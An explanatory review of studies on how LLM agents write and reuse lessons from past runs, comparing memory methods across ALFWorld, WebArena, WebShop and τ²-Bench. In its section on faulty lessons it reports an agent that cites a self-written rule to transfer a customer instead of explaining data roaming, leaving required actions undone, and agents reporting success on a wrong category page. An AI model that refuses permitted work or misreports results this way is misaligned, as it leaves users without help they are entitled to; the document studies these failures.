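Each agent started with an empty memory and worked through a series of tasks. A control program with access to the correct outcomes passed only the failed runs to the model that wrote the lessons. Neither the agent nor this model received a score, a correct answer or an explanation, and nobody told them that the selected runs had all failed. The model therefore had to work out from each run whether something had gone wrong and why.

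The researchers tried ReasoningBank and two other frameworks, none of which changes the model's weights. SkillOpt edits a single instruction document and keeps an edit only if it improves results on validation tasks. The model never sees those results, but the check gives SkillOpt outside information that the other two lack. Evo-Harness updates the general strategies and specialised procedures that the model gets from its harness, the program around it.

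The ten models ranged from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol. The four environments were ALFWorld, τ²-Bench-Verified, WebShop and a corrected edition of WebArena. In ALFWorld, the agent moves through a simulated house by typing commands such as "go to drawer 1". In τ²-Bench-Verified, it serves the customers of a simulated airline, shop and phone company.

For each model, the researchers chose tasks that it had failed in all three trial runs. On the WebArena sites, the agents used ReasoningBank and solved between 3.5 and 15.4 per cent of their failed tasks when they retried them with the new lesson in memory. On held-out tasks from the same sites, most agents did no better than before. For example, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 11.1 per cent of its failed tasks on the forum site, but the number of held-out tasks it solved there fell from 15 out of 27 to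 13. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 7 to 2.

A few configurations did improve. On WebShop, which scores each purchase by how well it matches the request, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score with SkillOpt rose from 21.6 to 32.2 per cent. But GLM-5.1's score with SkillOpt barely changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues call the overall pattern a repair-generalisation gap. The individual test sets are small, so the best evidence for the gap is that it recurs across frameworks, models and environments.

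It also persisted when the researchers extended the ALFWorld series to 800 tasks for three of the models. Held-out success fell further for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with Evo-Harness and levelled off for the smallest model with SkillOpt. Too little experience is therefore unlikely to explain it.

Even the recovery rates may overstate the effect of the lessons. An agent that solves a task 10 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of failing all three trial runs and the run it learns from. Its next attempt would still have a 10 per cent chance of success without any lesson.

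Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, measured how much retries help without any memory. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 64.3 per cent of single attempts, but solved 73.6 per cent of tasks at least once in eight attempts. They argue that a learning method should have to outperform plain retries with the same feedback.

### Four kinds of faulty lesson

To find out why so few lessons transferred, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators compare lessons with the failed runs they were drawn from. The annotators looked for four kinds of fault, and a lesson could have several.

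False success means crediting an action that contributed to the failure. In ALFWorld, an agent had 30 steps to find a statue and look at it under a desk lamp. It used the first 20 steps to check ten drawers. It then found the statue on the first shelf, but left it there and searched elsewhere for the lamp until it ran out of steps. In the resulting lesson, the agent was praised for finishing one type of container before starting another, even though this habit had used up most of its steps.

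Misattribution means blaming the wrong cause or missing the right one. One agent had to open a shop's category page for "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves", which was under office products. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", under home storage, and reported success. The lesson drawn from this failure advised later agents to confirm their location from the page's labels and filters. But the agent had read the labels correctly and mistakenly accepted a category with a similar name.

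Distortion means stating a sound observation without its conditions or with more certainty than the evidence supports. One example is the shopping agent's rule to always go back from a results page. An agent that followed this rule could never open a product, so it could never buy one.

Harmful guidance is an unsupported judgement written as an instruction, and it can cause new failures. After one failed customer service run, a model wrote a rule to stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a person after three failed explanations. Later, another customer asked which buttons to press to turn on data roaming. The agent had planned to explain this, but it cited the rule and transferred the customer instead, leaving six required actions undone.

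In a third conversation, the agent told the customer to look in the phone's menus for "run_speed_test", the name of an internal command. When the customer couldn't find it, the agent treated the confusion as a reason to transfer them. The researchers didn't rerun these conversations without the rule, so the conversations might have failed anyway.

The table gives the percentage of reviewed lessons or edits with each fault. Qwen3.5 is the 27-billion-parameter version.

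| Environment | Model and framework | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5, SkillOpt | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3.5, ReasoningBank | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
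| τ²-Bench | Qwen3.5, SkillOpt | 37.8 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3.5, Evo-Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5, SkillOpt | 43.3 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5, Evo-Harness | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 19.7 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 23.0 |

With Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower misattribution rate than Qwen3.5 in 10 of 12 comparisons, but it still misattributed between a quarter and two fifths of its failures. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary tasks, because the model had repeatedly failed these tasks and may not have understood them.

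An agent can ignore a faulty lesson, so a high error rate in memory doesn't necessarily cause many failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52 per cent of these failures, the agent had followed a particular item in its memory, and the item was usually wrong.

### Why correct lessons may not transfer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether removing faulty lessons would solve the problem by keeping only those that people had verified as correct. They did this in five configurations, two with ReasoningBank and three with Evo-Harness. Recovery on the original tasks rose modestly in all five, but in four of them, final held-out scores were at or below the score with no lessons.

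On inspection, even the correct lessons were tied to the steps and conditions of the original task. For instance, "look on the shelves before the drawers" would have helped the agent looking for the statue, but it may waste time in a house where the next object is in a drawer. The lesson needs to specify more accurately when it applies, and a single failed run provides little evidence of when that is.

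The researchers then gave Qwen3.5 more information to learn from. In one version of the experiment, the model that wrote the lessons could see the official verdict on each run, and sometimes the actions the agent should have taken. In another, it could return to the environment for up to 20 more actions to investigate the failure. Both versions improved held-out results by a limited amount, and 20 actions were not much better than 5. Learning from successful runs produced larger gains, and learning from a mixture of successes and failures generally produced gains in between.

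A successful run may be more informative than a failed one because it contains a whole sequence of actions that works. A failed run might rule out one of 20 possible actions at some step, leaving 19. Ouyang and colleagues' results on shopping tasks fit this explanation, since lessons from successes accounted for 14 of the 20 additional tasks their agent completed.

But the successful and failed runs in this comparison came from different tasks. The successful runs came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failed runs from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from the easier tasks may transfer better partly because those tasks have more in common with the held-out ones. A cleaner test would compare successful and failed runs of the same tasks.

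Other studies also find that transfer depends on scope. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that freely written lessons often helped with close variants of the original task but did harm in cases just outside their scope, and that broad, vague lessons did more damage than specific ones. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents learned from their own failures in some environments but not in others.

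### How a deleted rule comes back

Suppose the shopping agent keeps its mistaken rule against the colour filter for a month. It types the colour into the search box instead, and most of its purchases still succeed. An engineer then deletes the rule but keeps the month's records. None of the successful purchases used the filter, so when a model next summarises them, it writes a new rule, "put the colour in the search box, not the filter". This restores the mistake to memory, and a month of successful purchases now appears to support it.

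*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The rule affects a run, and a model then derives the same error from the record of that run, without needing to see the original rule. This differs from simple reuse, in which an agent keeps retrieving the original rule. To get rid of the error, the engineer would have to remove the original rule and any rules already derived from the affected runs, and either remove those runs or keep them out of later summaries.

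To look for this in practice, Wang and colleagues recorded which lessons were in the agent's context during each run, so they could identify every new lesson's "parents", the older lessons that were in context during the runs it came from. They flagged a lesson as harmful if held-out success was at least 5 percentage points lower when the agent retrieved it than when it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld.

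This correlation doesn't establish that one lesson caused the error in the next. If both lessons concern heating food, for example, and those tasks are unusually hard, agents will fail more often when they retrieve either lesson, even if both are correct. The audit also didn't check whether the later lesson contained the same mistake as its parent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they don't have the group sizes that would show how reliable the rates are. To test causation, researchers could put a known error into an agent's memory, let the agent work for a while, delete the error, and check whether it reappears more often than it arises in an agent that never had it.

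A smaller experiment did test the immediate effect of wrong advice. Wang and colleagues gave an agent the same 30 AppWorld tasks with no advice, with correct advice, and with advice on the same subjects that contained an incorrect rule. The agent completed about 7 tasks (23 per cent) with no advice, 12 (40 per cent) with correct advice and 6 (20 per cent) with wrong advice. The correct advice clearly helped. The difference of about one task between wrong advice and no advice is too small to show that the wrong advice did harm.

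### Keeping records and discarding advice

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of past runs but not the lessons drawn from them. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves up to five similar runs, and a model can turn them into advice for that task alone. Afterwards the program deletes the advice and stores the new run with its outcome. The agent therefore can't retrieve wrong advice for a later task, and the model has to derive new advice from the records.

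The program chooses among four ways to use old runs. It can supply them to the agent unchanged, extract action patterns from successes, extract a general strategy from successes, or derive warnings from failures. To choose, it looks up to ten similar past tasks and calculates a score for each option:

score = average success − cost of writing advice + 0.5 × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

*N* is the number of past tasks it looked up, and *n* is how many of those used the option. The square root term gives a bonus to options with little data, for the same reason that Narya tries repairs that currently look worse. The average gives more weight to recent tasks and to those most like the new one.

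In the paper's constructed example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The penalty for writing advice is 0.20, compared with 0.05 in the real experiments.

| Option | Past uses | Average success | After cost | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unchanged | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Action patterns | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| General strategy | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
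| Warnings from failures | 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

The program chooses warnings. The model uses three failed runs, with a tomato, a potato and a mug, to write that the agent must hold the object before heating it, heat it before putting it on the table, and go straight to the microwave instead of searching the cupboards. The agent then completes the task in six steps.

Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence over ten rounds of learning with 50 tasks each, and measured success on held-out tasks after every round. They used three models and three environments: ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (which sets elementary science tasks). They compared Anti-Persistence with memories that held past runs, written lessons, or both. The table gives the final percentage of held-out tasks completed, averaged over three repetitions.

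| Model and environment | No memory | Runs | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
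| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9 per cent, compared with 53.5 for runs alone, 49.0 for lessons alone and 49.3 for both. It also needed the fewest model calls on average, even though it sometimes used one to write advice. The paper also tested four baseline agents, and Anti-Persistence came first among all the methods in seven of the nine settings. Both exceptions used Gemma. In ScienceWorld, storing both runs and lessons did better, though the difference was smaller than the variation between repetitions of Anti-Persistence. In ALFWorld, Reflexion came first with 98.0 per cent.

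The paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, overstates these results. Agents with stored lessons did better than agents with no memory in all nine settings, and agents with both lessons and stored runs did worse than agents with no memory in only one, Llama-4-Scout in ScienceWorld. However, adding lessons to stored runs lowered success in seven of the nine settings.

Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use the records, so its lead doesn't come only from discarding advice. A narrower test kept the rest of the method but stored the advice for later tasks. With Llama-4-Scout, success fell from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent in ALFWorld, below the result without memory, and from 46.3 to 34.0 per cent in WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell by 3.3 points in ALFWorld and 6.7 in WebShop. This is the paper's best evidence that storing advice does harm, and the harm was greater for Llama-4-Scout, the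 weaker model.

Discarding advice also has a drawback, because the agent must derive even reliable rules again for each task. Keeping only vetted rules might avoid this. In a separate WebShop test, having GPT-5.5 screen new lessons raised the success rate of an ordinary lesson memory from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when Wang and colleagues permanently added the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

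### Errors copied from past runs

A stored run can mislead an agent even if nobody has written a lesson from it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored run was good, but when the run was bad, the agent repeats its error.

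The experiments tested three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent retrieved past runs from a memory to use as examples. The fixed memory contained 100 to 180 examples, and the other memories started with the same examples and added new runs. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, but tests of the driving agent with two stronger models showed similar trends. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

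| What the memory added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run was worse than storing none. To test whether errors in the stored runs were responsible, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the planned paths in them with correct ones. Its success rate rose immediately. When every run was stored, or only those that a model approved, the gap between the agent's results with corrected and uncorrected examples grew as it worked. Because the researchers changed only the content of the examples, this is stronger evidence that errors spread through memory than Wang and colleagues' comparison of flagged lessons.

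It also suggests a weakness of Anti-Persistence, which keeps runs without checking that every action in them was right. Wrong advice can affect a run before the program deletes the advice, and a later agent may copy that run or receive new advice based on it. Anti-Persistence stores outcomes, so it can separate successes from failures when it writes advice, but a successful run can still contain mistakes.

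Deleting poor examples works only with a good verifier of the agent's results. Xiong and colleagues deleted examples that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When they checked results against the correct answers, this raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. When a model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because the model sometimes deleted useful examples.

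### When the memory keeps growing

Memory can help for a long time before it starts to do harm. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 450 coding tasks and periodically tested it on the first 50 and on 50 unseen tasks. With either ReasoningBank or Agent Workflow Memory, the success rate on both sets first rose above the rate without memory and later fell below it, sooner on the unseen tasks. A company that evaluated such a memory after the first few dozen tasks might therefore approve it just before it began to do harm.

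The researchers suggest two possible causes. New entries may crowd out useful older ones during retrieval, and the agent may repeatedly retrieve wrong lessons. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) also found that continually updating memory for new tasks can make it less useful for earlier ones, even though the model's weights stay the same.

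Song and colleagues' own method, Hippo, slows this growth through consolidation, merging or replacing entries as new evidence arrives. The agent attempts each task eight times. A model reviews the attempts and treats a success with faulty reasoning as another case to learn from. It then writes one lesson with explicit conditions by comparing the attempts, and checks that lesson against similar ones in memory. It can discard a duplicate, or replace an old lesson with a new one that specifies when each piece of advice applies.

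After 400 tasks, Hippo's memory held 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. The agent solved 86 per cent of the early tasks and 82 per cent of the unseen ones. The best results with the other two memories were 62 and 60 per cent. A version of Hippo that only added lessons scored 72 and 66 per cent. Each test set had only 50 tasks and all the methods followed the same task order, so the decline might begin earlier or later in another series of tasks.

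Consolidation can also make a memory worse. On WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.2 per cent of tasks without memory, 70.1 per cent with lessons appended and never deleted, and 72.9 per cent with Hippo. When the model could freely edit and merge existing entries, it completed only 54.6 per cent. In Hippo's normal procedure, entries that the model doesn't delete keep their original wording, which may keep their conditions from gradually disappearing.

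Comparing attempts mattered more than deletion in this test. When the model summarised each attempt separately and only appended the results, success was 61.3 per cent, 8.8 points lower than with comparison. Deletion added another 2.8 points. Deletion made a much larger difference after 400 coding tasks, as would be expected if the harm from unpruned lessons builds up over time.

Hippo and Anti-Persistence reach opposite conclusions about whether an agent should keep its lessons, and these papers don't compare the two approaches directly. Hippo's lessons may be worth keeping because each draws on eight attempts at the same task. A company that can't collect that much evidence for every lesson has more reason to follow Wang and colleagues and discard its lessons.

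### What the benchmarks leave out

Testing failure lessons on held-out tasks, separate from the source tasks, makes the lessons look less useful than they may be in practice, because real failures recur. Suppose a lesson memory solves 10 per cent of previously failed tasks when they recur, but lowers success on all other tasks by 2 percentage points. The memory raises overall success if more than one task in six repeats an earlier failure. A coding agent that runs the same build every day may well exceed that share, while a research assistant that answers a different question each time probably won't.

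Some benchmarks contain near-repeats of the same task, which can overstate how well lessons transfer. WebArena creates many tasks from templates by changing names and other details. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the agent learned how to create a project and add members to it. It then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks that it had always failed without memory. Song and colleagues examined retrieval for 752 WebArena tasks, and 363 of them had a lesson available from the same template. Gains on such tasks are real, but they don't show that the agent can handle a different kind of request.

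Hippo's eight attempts would also be hard to reproduce outside a benchmark. The researchers run them in separate copies of a website and restore the site between experiments. A deployed shopping agent can't buy the same jacket eight times to find out which method works best. On WebArena, the model that reviews the attempts also receives the official result and the reference answer, neither of which exists for a real customer's request. (On coding tasks it works without them.)

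None of these tests changes the environment in a way that makes a correct lesson wrong. Xiong and colleagues simulated changing conditions by grouping similar tasks so that one kind followed another, and performance usually stayed close to normal. But the right answer to each task didn't change. If a phone company moves the roaming switch to another menu, its customer service agent will still have records of a procedure that used to work, and both Hippo and Anti-Persistence could detect the change only from new failures.

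Success rates also count every failure equally. An unnecessary transfer to a human adviser may delay a customer by ten minutes, while a wrong change to a health record could lead to the wrong treatment. A memory that prevents twenty unnecessary transfers and causes one wrong record change would look like a clear improvement on a benchmark.

The longest series in these studies had about 2,400 tasks, and Zhao and colleagues' longest had 800. A customer service agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day would exceed both totals within three days. None of the experiments had an engineer regularly read the memory and remove bad lessons, so they don't show how much of the decline ordinary maintenance would prevent.

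## Testing a lesson before storing it and showing it only when needed

An agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day can write lessons faster than an engineer can check them, but a program can do part of the checking by testing each lesson before storing it, to keep out those with the wrong cause or scope. The program can also withhold a stored lesson until the agent encounters the failure it describes, so that a flawed lesson has fewer chances to do harm. Sentry, the program behind the advice about empty search pages, does both, using a simple test.

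### How Sentry handles a failure

Sentry keeps its lessons in a playbook outside the agent's context. At every step, it first checks whether the website can carry out the agent's action. If not, Sentry asks the agent for a corrected action. If the action is valid, a language model checks the last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation for signs that the agent is stuck or relying on something it hasn't observed. If the model finds none, the agent continues without advice.

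Suppose the shopping agent has searched for the navy jacket three times in nearly the same words and found nothing. The model identifies a lack of progress, labels it "repetition or looping" and cites the three empty pages as evidence. The six other available labels include stopping too early, inventing facts and drifting away from the customer's request. The program then looks up lessons for the same type of failure that share at least one label with the diagnosis. It gives the agent up to five of the closest matches, normally with no more than two on the same label. One lesson in a playbook published by Ji and colleagues at Stanford is to change one meaningful term when a query keeps returning the same irrelevant page.

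Sentry waits ten more rounds, then the model assesses whether the agent has stopped repeating itself and resumed useful work. The model does not have access to the task's final score. If the agent has recovered, the model writes a new lesson from the episode; otherwise, Sentry stores nothing.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, for the agent and every part of Sentry. WebShop tasks are scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a near match. On 100 of these tasks, Sentry raised the average score from 0.170 to 0.468, while the best of four other programs that intervene during a run reached 0.264. On 50 software issues, Sentry raised the share solved from 20 to 30 per cent.

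Much of the WebShop gain came from completing more purchases. Purchases rose from 23 to 79, but exact matches to the request rose only from 6 to 14. If a run without a purchase earns nothing, the average purchase scored about 0.74 without Sentry and 0.59 with it. The playbook includes lessons to buy when few actions remain. This makes sense on a benchmark that gives partial credit, but a customer who asked for a navy jacket might prefer no purchase to a black one.

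### The harm from lessons that are always in view

ACE keeps its playbook in the agent's context, including advice about failures that aren't happening. In one run, the agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives, as its recovery rules suggested, and never bought it. In two tests by Ji and colleagues, the harm from lessons that didn't apply outweighed the benefit of those that did, on average. Removing the failure lessons from the playbook raised the average reward on 50 held-out WebShop tasks from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, an adaptation of Mind2Web that lets the agent retry a rejected action, it raised the average share of steps completed from 56.2 to 64.3 per cent.

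But removing them also shortened the playbook, and a shorter context may help by itself. Another experiment kept Sentry's lessons and varied how the agent received them. The table shows results on held-out tasks, with Mind2Web Replay results given as proportions from 0 to 1.

| What the agent received | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Detection and general repair advice, no lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
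| Lessons after a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, plus the whole playbook at all times | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Lessons after a matching failure, with new ones added during the test | 0.495 | 0.729 |

Placing the whole playbook in the context lowered both scores, even though the agent still received the matching lessons after each failure. But the agent did better with the whole playbook than with no lessons. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of distracting advice from that of longer text either. The researchers could have separated them by adding the same amount of irrelevant text.

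Advice can also do harm when the agent isn't failing. Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether the agent needed help, so Sentry gave advice at every scheduled point. The average WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent earned without Sentry.

Performance also depends on which lessons are retrieved. In the held-out tests, the WebShop reward was 0.33 with lessons retrieved at random, 0.43 with lessons that matched the broad type of failure, and 0.50 with lessons that also matched the label.

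### Recoveries that would have happened anyway

To measure the effect of the advice itself, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the moment when Sentry was about to intervene. One copy of each run received the advice, and the other continued without it. According to Sentry's verifier, 121 of the advised copies recovered (60.5 per cent), compared with 67 of the unadvised copies (33.5 per cent). The advised copy's final score was better in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and equal in 101. Because both copies in each pair started from the same state, this is strong evidence that the advice helps on average.

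The experiment also shows that Sentry's test of a lesson could credit the advice with a recovery that had another cause. In 55 pairs, both copies recovered, so 45 per cent of the recoveries with advice also occurred without it. In normal use, Sentry observes only the advised run and would store a lesson from each of those recoveries. The shopping agent could make the same mistake by crediting a shorter query when the search service had come back.

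Storing lessons only from episodes where the agent recovered is still useful. When Sentry stored a lesson from every episode, the WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343. But the program has to compare runs with and without a lesson to find out whether the lesson caused a recovery.

### Treating a lesson as a hypothesis

*When Should Agents Remember?* uses this comparison when deciding whether to store a lesson. Its method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), treats each lesson as a hypothesis and searches for cases that prove it wrong.

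A hypothesis has four fields: a precondition, a behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier. In the paper's example, the precondition is that a customer asks for a round-trip flight and gives the origin, destination and dates. The behaviour is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search that contains both dates and the right trip type, and the verifier checks the state of the booking database.

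The program adds the lesson to the agent's memory temporarily and runs it on three sets of test cases. By default, it uses 8 target cases, where the lesson should help, 16 counterexamples, where it might do harm, and 16 tasks that the agent already solves. The counterexamples include cases close to the edge of the precondition and decoys that look like target cases but need different behaviour. With scores from 0 to 1, the program then calculates three numbers:

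- gain = average change in score on the target cases
- failure rate = share of counterexamples where the score drops or the expected effect doesn't occur
- damage = average loss of score on tasks already solved, counting any improvement as zero

It stores the lesson only if the gain is at least 0.03, the failure rate is at most 0.05 and the damage is at most 0.01. There are so few cases that a lesson has to pass all 16 counterexamples, since one failure would be a rate of 0.0625. When scores are either 0 or 1, the lesson also can't cause any solved task to fail. The minimum gain is easier to meet, since one extra success in eight target cases is a gain of 0.125.

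If a lesson helps on the target cases but fails on counterexamples that a narrower precondition would exclude, FGSE narrows the precondition once and tests the lesson again on new cases. After storing a lesson, FGSE keeps checking whether the expected effect occurs, and stops retrieving the lesson if the effect is missing too often. Sentry has no way to retire lessons.

### An invented example: two versions of the jacket lesson

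Suppose the shopping agent proposes "always broaden the query", and the program tests it on ten target cases and ten counterexamples. The target cases are long queries that return nothing. Most of the counterexamples are requests, such as waterproof boots in size 9, where the first search already finds the right product. In two others, the search service is down, so the agent should report the outage instead of changing the query.

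The program then narrows the lesson to "if three searches in a row return nothing relevant, and other searches work, remove one descriptive word". It tests this version on new cases. The invented results are:

| Version | Target cases solved, before and after | Counterexamples failed | Solved tasks lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always broaden | 2, then 7 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Narrow and retest |
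| Broaden only after repeated empty results | 2, then 7 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Store |

Both versions have a gain of 0.5, so a program that checked only target cases would have stored "always broaden". With a failure rate of 0.8 and damage of 0.3, that version fails the gate.

The gate can also reject a lesson with a mistaken cause. Suppose the agent blames the colour filter for an outage and proposes a rule against using it. Once the search service works again, the agent will solve the same target cases with or without the filter, so the gain is zero and the program doesn't store the rule.

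### What ten passed tests can show

If a lesson fails on a share *p* of all relevant counterexamples, the chance that it passes ten independent ones is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For *p* = 0.26, this is about 5 per cent. Ten tests without a failure are therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The narrowed jacket lesson could still spoil as many as one in four of the searches it shouldn't affect. With FGSE's 16 counterexamples, that upper limit falls to about 17 per cent. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, the program would need 59 independent tests without a failure.

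Testing more lessons lets more faulty ones pass by luck. If 100 faulty lessons each fail on 10 per cent of relevant counterexamples, about 19 will pass all 16 tests. The paper proves a guarantee for a gate that allows for this uncertainty, but its main experiments use the raw failure rate, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and represent the cases the agent will meet. Ten requests for the same boots in different sizes provide little more information than one. The choice of counterexamples therefore matters. With about eight tests per lesson, FGSE's targeted selection exposed roughly twice as many harmful lessons as random selection.

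### How well the gate worked

In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had enough gain on the target cases to pass a test of gain alone, but failed on an average of 22.8 per cent of counterexamples.

The most informative results come from removing one part of the method at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the percentage of stored lessons that worsened results on held-out cases.

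| Version | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8 | 78.8 | 3.6 |
| No counterexamples | 37.4 | 75.8 | 10.6 |
| No tests on solved tasks | 38.2 | 76.9 | 8.1 |
| No target cases | 36.8 | 74.9 | 8.2 |
| No narrowing | 37.1 | 75.4 | 4.4 |
| Free text instead of four fields | 35.6 | 72.9 | 11.3 |
| A language model as the verifier | 36.7 | 74.1 | 9.4 |

Without counterexamples, the share of harmful lessons almost tripled, but task success fell by only 2 to 3 points. An average success rate can therefore hide a large difference in memory quality. Storing lessons as free text reduced success the most, which suggests that writing down a lesson's conditions is at least as valuable as testing it.

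FGSE also completed more AppWorld tasks than ACE with the same model, 78.8 per cent compared with 68.2. Its lead was smaller on WebArena, where it scored 39.2 per cent with GPT-4o and the best competing method scored 36.7.

### Letting the agent check the evidence

WikiTrace, the system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, stores lessons without testing them but lets the agent check them later. Each lesson links to a summary of why its source run succeeded or failed, and to that run's full trajectory. The agent has all the lessons in its context from the start. Its instructions are to open the source run when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

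The links can expose a lesson that misstates what happened. In one household task, an agent without the links followed a lesson that the task was over once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The lesson contradicted the run it came from, and the agent failed the task, which it could solve without memory.

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked evidence. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed in 6.5 per cent of cases with the lessons alone and 4.5 per cent with the linked evidence. Rerunning those tasks without memory gave a failure rate of 9.7 per cent, because the agent's results vary from run to run.

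The paper attributes the improvement to the evidence, but the agent with unlinked lessons also wasn't told to check them. In the text-based games, WikiTrace did better by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where the agent opened no source. In those runs, the agent reported using 19 to 28 per cent fewer lessons, so the instructions may have made it more selective. Reading the evidence probably helped too, since the largest advantage, 17.3 points, came when an action had failed and the agent searched past runs for a specific fact.

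In two environments, lessons from failed runs gave better scores than lessons from successful runs, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. But lessons from failed runs also made the agent fail more tasks that it could otherwise solve. Without links from the lessons to the runs they came from, this happened in more than 9 per cent of cases in both environments. Adding links reduced the rate to 7.1 per cent in one environment but only to 8.9 per cent in the other. The agent can use a link to check a lesson against the original run, but it may not do so, or may misread the run in the same way as the model that wrote the lesson.

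### Reminders from a second agent

An agent can also fail to use what it learned earlier in the same task, even though the information may still be in its context. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that retry a command after it has failed, or break a requirement they had already identified. The paper's system, developed at Meta, adds a separate memory agent that decides when to remind the working agent.

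The memory agent runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals. It reads the recent steps and updates three kinds of record: private notes on progress, stable facts such as file paths, and past attempts with their results. It then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next step or sends nothing. Its instructions discourage it from giving broad advice or repeating what is already visible.

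With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the work, success rose from 37.6 to 45.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0 to 61.8 per cent on the customer service tasks of τ²-Bench. Part of these gains may come from adding a stronger model, since the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points when Opus 4.6 did the work itself.

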